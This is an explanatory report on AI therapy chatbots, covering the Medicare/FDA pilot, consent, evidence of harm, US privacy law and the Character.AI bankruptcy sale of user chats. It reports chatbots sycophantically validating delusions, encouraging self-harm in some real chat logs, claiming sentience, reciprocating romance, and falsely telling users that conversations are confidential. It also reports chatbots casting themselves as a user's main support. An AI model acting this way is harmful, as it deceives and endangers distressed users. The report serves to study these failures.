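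Harper told Fierce Healthcare that clinician availability limits Limbic less than it does conventional services, and that the low payments in ACCESS favor technology. Both statements imply that each clinician will look after many patients. Limbic's press release doesn't give the number of patients per clinician.

Because Limbic waives the patient's share of the payments, it can earn at most $144 per patient in the first year. If treatment consists of twelve 20-minute sessions, or four hours of conversation, and a clinician costs $60 an hour, that would buy less than two and a half hours of the clinician's time, with nothing left for software or administration. On those assumptions, Limbic could not afford to have someone listen to every session, whereas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth monitored every message in the Therabot trial.

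Clinicians will therefore depend on software to flag patients who need attention. If it misses a hint about suicide, nobody may notice until a clinician reviews the session, possibly days later. Supervision is still valuable for slower problems, such as a patient who has stopped improving, but it protects much less against a sudden crisis. The FDA would learn more from the pilot if companies reported how long clinicians took to respond to alerts.

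The FDA has at least made the products easier to track by giving behavioral health devices in the pilot their own product code. A researcher could use the code to search for injury reports about these devices without also getting reports about older therapy apps.

### What patients agree to

ACCESS organizations must get a patient's consent before enrolling them. When the care involves a TEMPO device, they also owe the patient what lawyers at Hogan Lovells call "enhanced consent", meaning that they disclose the pilot and the sharing of data with the FDA. CMS's *Beneficiary Notices* offers optional wording for this. It tells the patient that:

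- the device is part of an FDA pilot
- the organization will collect and report data on the device's performance
- the FDA has not yet evaluated how well the device works for this use
- the FDA may receive data about the patient's use of it

Patients can agree aloud, in writing or by accepting terms and conditions. The third statement is the most important, and CMS was right to put it plainly, because a patient who hears "Medicare" and "FDA" in the same call might otherwise assume that the government has approved the treatment.

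The wording omits much of what a study participant would normally learn, including the foreseeable risks and the alternative treatments. It leaves a space for a "brief description" of the device, but does not specifically require the organization to say that an AI will conduct the therapy. It also does not mention that the organization earns more if the patient's scores improve. An organization can add all of this information, and state or federal law may require some of it.

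Leaving is also harder than in a study, where participants may withdraw at any time. Under the CMS wording, patients can end their enrollment only after 90 days. Before then, they could presumably stop answering the calls, but they could not switch to another ACCESS provider for the same condition, even if their depression was getting worse.

Limbic's approach to recruitment also raises a concern about consent. *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, its pitch to groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for Medicare costs, offers to find suitable patients in claims data. Limbic would then enroll them "in your physician's name", with the doctor's approval and a period in which patients can opt out. ACCESS requires consent, but an opt-out treats silence as agreement. Limbic may intend to ask everyone who doesn't opt out for consent, but the pitch doesn't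 make this clear.

Patients may also find it hard to refuse an offer that comes in their doctor's name. Medicare pays referring doctors a fee for helping coordinate ACCESS care, and patients may not know about the fee.

Better consent would let patients decide whether to accept an unproven treatment, but it would not show whether the treatment works or make clinicians respond faster. It is also a weaker safeguard for people who have no other care, since they may agree to almost anything that offers help. Before the first session, Limbic could have a person call each patient to explain that the therapist is an AI, that there may be no human listening live, and how to reach a clinician. The caller could then ask the patient to repeat those points in their own words, and might notice confusion or suicidal thoughts that were not in the records.

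## What harm has been reported from chatbots outside the device rules?

The FDA does not require reports of harm from general assistants, companion bots and wellness apps, so the evidence comes from developers' own statistics, outside tests, doctors' case reports, surveys and lawsuits.

### How often users show signs of distress

The most detailed figures from a developer are more than a year old. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show certain warning signs in a given week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, so even a tiny share would be many people.

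| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million, if the share has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Some people fall into more than one group. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially, because small measurement errors can have a large effect when a sign is rare. For example, if 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found all 70 but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would count about 170.

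OpenAI gave no new rates in its February 2026 update. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) describes the company's first report on teenagers' use, released in October 2026. Fewer than 2 percent of teens talked with ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. Teens took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its safeguards work, but many of those chats might have ended just as soon without a reminder.

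Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied how a chatbot might distort its users' judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations collected over one week in December 2025. Anthropic reported that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and one in 1,200 showed severe attachment.

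Anthropic's rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people. Neither company followed users to find out what happened to them. Anthropic acknowledges that it measured the potential for harm and could not confirm actual harm.

### What tests of consumer chatbots found

OpenAI's figures also show how much one update can change a chatbot. A new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27 to 92 percent. But OpenAI wrote the standards, used them to train the model and chose the test conversations. The clinicians it hired to rate replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

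Independent researchers have since tested newer models. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). Each conversation began with a user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply 99.7 percent of the time, and nearly always named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

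The researchers then had the user decline help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly all ten refusals. In all five pairs of consecutive versions compared, the newer version stopped sooner. The newer versions are not necessarily more dangerous, because the Claude models still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which kept recommending help the longest, rarely asked about safety once the user had changed the subject.

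Nobody knows how persistently a chatbot should urge someone to seek outside help, and a user who keeps getting the same hotline number may leave. A good counselor would probably ask why the person doesn't want to call. Nepal and colleagues found that question in only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help.

#### Tests with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems. The team, from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, had clinicians write 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each with 18 chatbots. A second model graded the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria.

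The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent. It fell to 24.9 percent when the researchers added instructions telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and explaining how to respond safely. The instructions helped much more with some problems than with others.

| Safety criterion | Failure rate without the instructions | Failure rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 54% | 15% |
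| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Most of the chatbots followed instructions to avoid romance and dependence. Missed hints about suicide are harder to fix with an instruction, because the chatbot must first recognize the hint. Some models produce reasoning text before they reply, and in the saved text they often repeated a warning sign without connecting it to any danger.

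The best chatbots failed much less often than the average. Without the instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4 percent of the time. With the instructions, Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate, 7.5 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the newer models in the test, so a recent release date did not guarantee safety.

The researchers tested several versions of each scenario and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version, so these percentages are not the odds that a teenager will get a bad reply. Without the instructions, the failure rate was 19.9 percent in versions where the teen accepted outside help and 23.7 percent in versions where the teen declined it. The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards built into consumer apps.

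#### Tests of the apps themselves

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It reported in November 2025 that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025). A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the testing took place before the company made important safety updates.

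For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers working with Stanford psychiatrists had more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, all wellness products. They rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk but also identified a safer design, which suggests the harm isn't inherent in the technology.

OpenAI began rolling out a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests before and after the launch. The group again concluded that the product was an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Parents often got late alerts, or none, when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

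OpenAI objected that a parent's account can take hours to link to a teenager's, and that much of the testing may therefore have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert, according to Geo News. The group used just over a dozen accounts, too few to estimate how often alerts fail. Still, parents probably expect alerts to work the same evening they link an account.

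#### Real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from real users whose conversations had become delusional. The researchers found 69 messages in the logs that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56.4 percent of these messages. They encouraged self-harm or made it easier in response to 9.9 percent, or about seven messages.

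That is far worse than the 99.7 percent referral rate in the scripted tests. Newer models may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in the conversations. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts in the first message, while the real users may have done so late in a long exchange about something else. The sample also came from people whose conversations had already gone wrong, so it is weak evidence about typical users.

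### What doctors and long-term studies have found

Doctors have begun to publish cases of psychosis in heavy chatbot users. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and delusions (fixed false beliefs). Case reports describe what happened in more detail than statistics do, but the psychosis usually had possible causes other than chatbot use.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with manic psychosis. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs caused the psychosis, but the chatbot may have made it worse or harder to treat.

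In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions apparently began before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot more plausibly slowed his recovery than caused his illness.

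The youngest patient, described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), was a girl of 13. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages. The messages started three months before she went to hospital and included replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, cold symptoms and total insomnia, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

Research on the subject is still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

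Long-term studies have mostly examined loneliness and well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters, romantic partners and "therapists", and 439 of them responded again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to stay heavy users, and heavy users at follow-up spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being.

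The link was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in the intensity of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 of a standard deviation more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 of a standard deviation, too small for most people to notice. Because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, they could not tell whether the chatbot had displaced friends or whether unhappy people had withdrawn from friends and then turned to the chatbot.

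Experimental results are less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which using a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with a control group. Four weeks after the study, word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. But a chatbot with no average effect could still have harmed a few vulnerable people, such as those in the case reports.

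### Deaths and injuries alleged in lawsuits

The best-known suit concerns the death of Adam Raine. His parents allege he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and uploaded photos of self-harm. According to Cyber Daily, they claim the chatbot "recognised a medical emergency but continued to engage anyway".

Other families have since made similar claims. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reported on Austin Gordon, who died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and the group also alleges mental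 health harm to surviving users.

These are allegations. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances in these cases. A California court has combined a number of the suits into one proceeding.

The legal complaints are stronger evidence of what a chatbot wrote than of why someone died. Some quote chat logs, which a court can check, but a family's lawyers choose the passages, and even a complete log covers only part of a person's life. The deaths that led to lawsuits also became known because a relative found the conversations. Nobody knows how many other deaths involved chatbot conversations that no one thought to check, or how many people a chatbot persuaded to call for help.

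### How a chatbot could make someone worse

A chatbot may harm a vulnerable user by agreeing with them. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement, so models can learn to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user believes the neighbors are sending secret signals, a sycophantic chatbot may help interpret the signals rather than question the belief as a friend might. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy and the models' tendency to invent facts combine with a user's existing vulnerabilities to feed delusions.

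Anthropic found that sycophantic validation was the most common way that Claude might distort someone's view of reality, although sycophancy has declined in newer models. Users rated potentially distorting conversations more favorably than usual, and even those who seemed to have acted on a false belief rated their conversations well. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these cases.

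Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Because each reply depends on what came before, hundreds of messages that treat a delusion as true make another such message more likely. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that in the November 2025 tests of the four leading assistants, performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem and says its October 2025 models stayed more than 95 percent reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

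Failures depend on pressure from the user as well as the length of the conversation. When the simulated teenagers in the SAFE-Teen study kept pushing after a refusal, failure rates rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. Outside tests may still underestimate the problem, because their longest conversations had only about 20 exchanges, while the 13-year-old patient's log had thousands of messages.

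Attachment to chatbots may also lead to harm. In the chat logs of delusional users, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to misrepresent itself as sentient. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest treating intensive use as a possible behavioral addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their proposal is plausible but remains a viewpoint, without a study to test it.

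Finally, a chatbot may delay care by comforting someone enough that they tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She later died by suicide. A therapist who knew could have assessed the danger and involved her family, but she might have told no one even without the chatbot.

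Consistent with this concern, Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. OpenAI now lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it can notify when the user may need support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes reviewing safety notifications in under an hour. But the feature helps only people who set it up, and someone hiding their thoughts from everyone may not want to.

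### Do chatbots cause the distress?

People in distress seek out chatbots, so a large number of distressed users does not show that chatbots harm them. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are in crisis. Suppose also that half of them and a tenth of everyone else use a chatbot for support, and that it has no effect on anyone. The chatbot would have 10,400 users, of whom 500, or 4.8 percent, were in crisis, compared with about 0.6 percent of non-users.

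By the same reasoning, the counts cannot show that chatbots are safe. If a chatbot made a tenth of its distressed users worse and helped another tenth, the totals would look much the same as if it had no effect. Audits avoid this problem because researchers send every chatbot the same messages. But audits measure bad replies, and nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to an injury.

A chatbot can be partly responsible for how a crisis ends even if it did not cause the crisis, just as a hospital can give poor care for an illness it did not cause. The audits and chat logs therefore matter more for safety policy than the counts of distressed users, because they show that some products respond badly to the distressed users their makers know they have.

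#### Benefits have the same problem

Most reports of benefit are no stronger than the reports of harm. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 (3 percent) wrote, unprompted, that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. But the students judged the effect themselves, there was no comparison group, and the survey would have missed anyone who had died or quit the app because it made them worse.

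Short experiments provide better evidence of modest benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. It also describes how lonely people turned to companions for relief, but continued use could deepen their isolation. Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots have also found improvement, but those products had safeguards and supervision that a general assistant lacks.

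#### What would settle the matter

A randomized trial would give the clearest answer, but it would be hard to run. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to be harmful, and people in a control group could open ChatGPT anyway. Suicide attempts are also rare. If 0.5 percent of participants would attempt suicide in a year without the chatbot, a trial would need about 86,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 0.6 percent.

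Only the large developers have that many users, and they already change their products constantly. When a company adds an unproven safeguard that it believes is helpful, it could first introduce the safeguard for a random half of consenting adult users. Independent researchers could then use health records to compare emergency visits, suicide attempts and deaths in the two groups. This would show whether the safeguard prevented harm, which is more useful to a regulator than knowing whether chatbots are harmful on average.

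To find out whether chatbots do more good than harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use one. They could randomly offer people on a waiting list for therapy either a chatbot or regular phone calls from a trained volunteer, then follow both groups for a year. The comparison would be imperfect because some people in the second group would use a chatbot too, but it would still address the main question for someone who cannot find a therapist, which is whether a chatbot is better than the help they could otherwise get.

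### What a maker would owe after a death

If a family sued the maker of an authorized depression chatbot and attached conversations like those alleged in the Raine case, the lawsuit would normally start the 30-day period for reporting the death to the FDA. The maker would also have to investigate and tell the agency about any correction it then made to the chatbot to reduce the risk.

If ChatGPT were a medical device, the same rule on corrections would probably have covered OpenAI's October 2025 update to reduce unsafe replies to people in crisis. Instead, OpenAI published its figures voluntarily, chose what to measure and can decide whether to update them. When a death is linked to a general assistant, companion bot or wellness app that is not a medical device, the maker has no obligations to the FDA under federal device law.

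## Who protects what people tell a therapy chatbot?

The legal protection for a statement like "I have thought about ending my life" depends mostly on who receives it. The United States has no single law covering every conversation about health. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, and consumer protection law covers most other companies.

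| Who receives the sentence | Main privacy law | Who may read it | Sale and AI training | Can a court demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | Usually HIPAA, plus state confidentiality law | The therapist, and others involved in care or payment | Sale needs the patient's written authorization | Usually not, because of privilege |
| Chatbot supplied by a health provider | HIPAA | The provider and its contractors, for permitted purposes | Same limit on sale; training depends on the contract and on HIPAA | Unsettled |
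| Wellness app | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules and some state health-data laws | Staff, contractors and partners, as the privacy policy allows | Depends on the policy, the user's consent and the state | Probably |
| General assistant | FTC rules and state privacy laws | Staff and contractors, as the privacy policy allows | Training is often the default | Yes |

### Telling a human therapist

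HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who exchange billing information electronically. A therapist who takes only cash and files no electronic claims may not be covered, but state confidentiality and licensing rules still apply.

A therapist covered by HIPAA may share what a patient says without asking permission if it's for treatment, payment or running the practice. For example, an insurer might learn that the patient has depression. Notes that the therapist keeps separate from the medical record have stronger protection. The therapist may also break confidentiality to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but a patient who has thought about suicide isn't always in immediate danger. A good therapist would ask about plans, means and timing before deciding whether to call anyone.

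Confidentiality rules limit what a therapist may disclose voluntarily, while privilege limits what a court can force the therapist to disclose. The Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Law professor Ira Robbins explains in *Against an AI Privilege* that the Court relied on nearly uniform state law and on a clinical consensus that treatment requires confidentiality.

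The privilege has exceptions. Patients who sue over emotional distress may lose some of it because they have made their mental state part of the case. A reporter told the podcast CrisisTalk about a nurse practitioner whose employer fired her when she was nine months pregnant. She sued, and the employer subpoenaed her therapy transcripts and used them against her in court. Chatbots automatically produce transcripts, which preserve every word of a session that a therapist's notes might summarize in a few lines.

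### Telling a chatbot supplied by a health provider

If a hospital gives its patients a chatbot, the company that runs it for the hospital becomes a "business associate" under HIPAA. The company must sign a contract that limits how it uses patients' information. A foundation model developer that processes identifiable messages for that company generally needs a contract too.

Without authorization, the chatbot company cannot sell what a patient tells the chatbot. However, if its contract allows, the company can remove the details that identify the patient. HIPAA then no longer applies to the text, and the company may train a model on it or sell it.

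Limbic treats its Medicare patients through its own medical group, so HIPAA should cover their calls to its AI therapist. HIPAA might not cover conversations with Marlow, the imaginary prescription chatbot for depression. Suppose a psychiatrist prescribes Marlow and the patient downloads it directly from its maker. Even with the prescription, the maker may be neither a provider nor a business associate under HIPAA if it does not handle data for the psychiatrist or bill insurers.

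FDA authorization does not stop a therapy chatbot's maker from sharing patients' conversations with advertisers. The agency reviews the cybersecurity of connected devices, and since 2023 their makers have had to submit plans for finding and fixing security weaknesses. Those measures should keep hackers from reading the conversations, but the FDA sets no general rules on who may buy them or train AI models on them. Labeling may tell patients how the company uses their data without preventing bad practices.

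The law is unsettled on whether privilege covers conversations with a chatbot supplied by a provider. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that the privilege for legal advice already covers some conversations with non-lawyers, if those conversations are necessary for the lawyer's services. A patient could make a similar argument about a chatbot that her psychiatrist prescribed and uses to guide treatment. The argument would be much weaker if the psychiatrist never looked at the chatbot's output.

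### Telling a wellness app

Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy* that HIPAA does not cover most consumer apps. The main federal protection therefore comes from the FTC, which enforces the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If an app's maker promises that chats are private and then sends them to advertisers, the FTC can take the maker to court. If the maker openly says that it shares chats, a deception case is much harder to make, although the FTC could still argue that the practice is unfair.

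The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires a company to tell people when it has exposed their health information. The rule covers electronic health records that fall outside HIPAA, can draw information from more than one source, and exist mainly for the user. An app that combines conversations about mood with sleep data from a watch would probably qualify, but one that can only receive typed messages might not.

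An amended version of the rule, which took effect on July 29, 2024, clarifies that a breach includes a company's own unauthorized disclosure as well as a hacker's theft. If a covered app sent the user's sentence to an advertising platform without permission, its maker would have to notify the user and the FTC, and could face civil penalties if it didn't. But the rule mostly helps after the disclosure, and it does not stop the maker from collecting conversations or training on them.

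Some states go further:

- Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects health data it does not need for the service the user requested. Selling the data takes a separate signed authorization, and users can sue.
- California treats businesses that offer mental health apps as health providers under its medical confidentiality law, if they market the apps as facilitating mental health services.
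- Utah has prohibited suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or messages since May 2025, with some exceptions.

The same sentence can therefore have strong protection in Seattle and much less in a state without such a law.

#### What enforcement has cost companies

The best-known FTC cases concern services that used human clinicians or sold prescription discounts. More recent actions have involved a health website and a companion bot.

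| Company and year | Allegation or finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, 2023 | Shared information about users' health and prescriptions with advertising companies | $1.5 million penalty and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| BetterHelp, 2023 | Promised privacy, then shared email addresses and health questionnaire information with Facebook, Snapchat and others | $7.8 million for customers and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
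| Cerebral, 2024 | Exposed nearly 3.2 million people's information through tracking tools | More than $7 million and a ban on using health information for most advertising |
| Luka, maker of Replika, 2025 | Lacked a valid legal basis for processing data and adequate age checks, according to Italy's regulator | €5 million fine |
| Healthline, 2025 | Shared article titles that suggested a reader's diagnosis with advertisers, according to California | $1.55 million and limits on such sharing |

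About 800,000 BetterHelp customers were eligible for refunds, so the settlement came to less than $10 each. The ban on sharing probably matters more than the money, but it binds only BetterHelp. In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they use and share what people tell their companion chatbots. The FTC was conducting an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

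### Telling a general assistant

The FTC Act also applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the Health Breach Notification Rule probably does not cover an ordinary conversation with them. It is more likely to cover a feature that imports medical records or fitness tracker data. Washington's law might cover ordinary conversations because its definition of health data is broad. In most states, the developer's privacy policy and the user's settings largely determine what happens to what a user types.

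In late 2025, the terms for personal accounts differed in these ways:

- **ChatGPT:** OpenAI used conversations for training unless the user opted out. It normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.
- **Claude:** Anthropic asked users whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to yes. It kept chats for up to five years if they agreed, and normally for 30 days if they did not.
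- **Gemini:** Google used chats to improve its services while a user's activity setting was on, and people reviewed some of them. It kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

People may still read a user's chats after the user opts out of training, because developers also review conversations for safety. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, may see a conversation before the company notifies a user's trusted contact. Developers can also change these terms while someone is still confiding in the product.

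Courts have already let lawyers use chatbot conversations. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use a defendant's legal questions to Claude at trial, according to Roth and Wexler. The government had found the chats while searching the defendant's computer under a warrant. The judge's main reason was that Claude is not an attorney, and a judge could similarly reason that a therapy chatbot is not a therapist. In June 2026, prosecutors in another New York case defended a warrant that required OpenAI itself to provide a defendant's ChatGPT prompts.

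In civil cases, the opposing party will often ask the user for the conversations. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026), a defense lawyer's analysis, describes chatbot records as an emerging source of evidence in such cases. A parent in a custody dispute might have to hand over a chat about suicide. A judge can limit who sees it or refuse an irrelevant request, but the parent could not count on the legal privilege that protects conversations with a therapist.

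Users' chats can also be preserved or handed over in lawsuits that don't involve them. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. The court ended that ongoing duty in September, but later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations.

### Should conversations with a chatbot be privileged?

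Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, writing that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The best argument for it is that someone on a waiting list for therapy may have only a chatbot to talk to about suicide, without the privilege that protects a well-insured patient's conversations with a therapist.

Robbins opposes a legal privilege for chatbot conversations. He argues that established privileges protect a relationship with a person who owes duties to the speaker, such as a therapist who can lose their license for revealing a secret. A chatbot has no license, and its maker can rewrite its promises. The law firm Ifrah Law describes a four-part test that courts apply to proposed privileges. One part is whether disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach a correct decision. Courts have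 rarely accepted a new privilege without long tradition or wide adoption by the states.

Robbins also sees no evidence that a privilege would make people more candid, since they already tell chatbots sensitive things. But some people may be candid only because they wrongly believe the conversation is confidential, and they may say less once they see chat logs used in court.

He is more persuasive about accountability. After a suicide, the family could probably waive the dead person's privilege and use the chat log to sue the developer. But they might also need other users' conversations to show that the developer knew its chatbot often responded badly. A broad privilege could keep those conversations out of court and protect the company as much as its users.

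Robbins proposes confidentiality laws for uses such as mental health support. These laws would limit how long companies can keep conversations and what else they can do with them, require independent audits, and let judges supervise narrow exceptions for emergencies and serious cases. He also proposes that regulators treat false claims that a chat is "confidential" as deceptive.

Technology can provide some of the same protection. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, points out that a company cannot hand over a conversation it never keeps and cannot read. A model running on the user's own phone could keep conversations from the company, although a court could still demand any copy stored on the phone.

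Most people who use chatbots for therapy would benefit more from a confidentiality law than from a privilege. A privilege would protect their chats from demands in court, which few of them will ever face. It would not stop the company from reading, training on or selling the chats, and every user depends on how the company handles them.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

The companion-bot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), users had told its "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat was linked to a user profile and an IP address,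 and to risk scores if the company had flagged the user.

#### What users had been told

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". The company had updated the policy on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer.

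The timing matters because US bankruptcy law applies the privacy policy in force when a company files. If that policy bars transferring personal information, the company can sell the information only in a way the policy allows, or with court approval after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. Loosening the policy before filing may therefore make a sale easier. The Trustee wanted Character.AI to document its earlier policies and how it had told users about the changes.

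The characters made much simpler promises. The Trustee's filing quoted one that called itself "a safe, confidential space". In a January 2026 report, the Consumer Federation of America found that all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters it tested told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) says the federation sent the report to the bankruptcy judge in November. The federation warned that data brokers and advertising companies could abuse the chats. It also pointed out that the chats had become part of the company's language models, and that there was precedent for demanding the deletion of models built on improperly obtained data.

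#### The first bid and the states' objection

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for any sale of user data. Character.ai's draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the lead bidder. It offered $10 million in cash and would have received a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit its use of the data.

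Forty-two attorneys general filed an objection on November 23. They argued that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and chats written by minors, and that federal law barred the company from sharing data from children under 13 without a parent's permission. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to honor requests to delete data and could have resold the data. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

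Character.AI had also asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge let the bid open the auction only if the company named the backer, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The court also ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

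#### The terms after the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The whole bid comes to about $1.50 per US account, a price that includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property.

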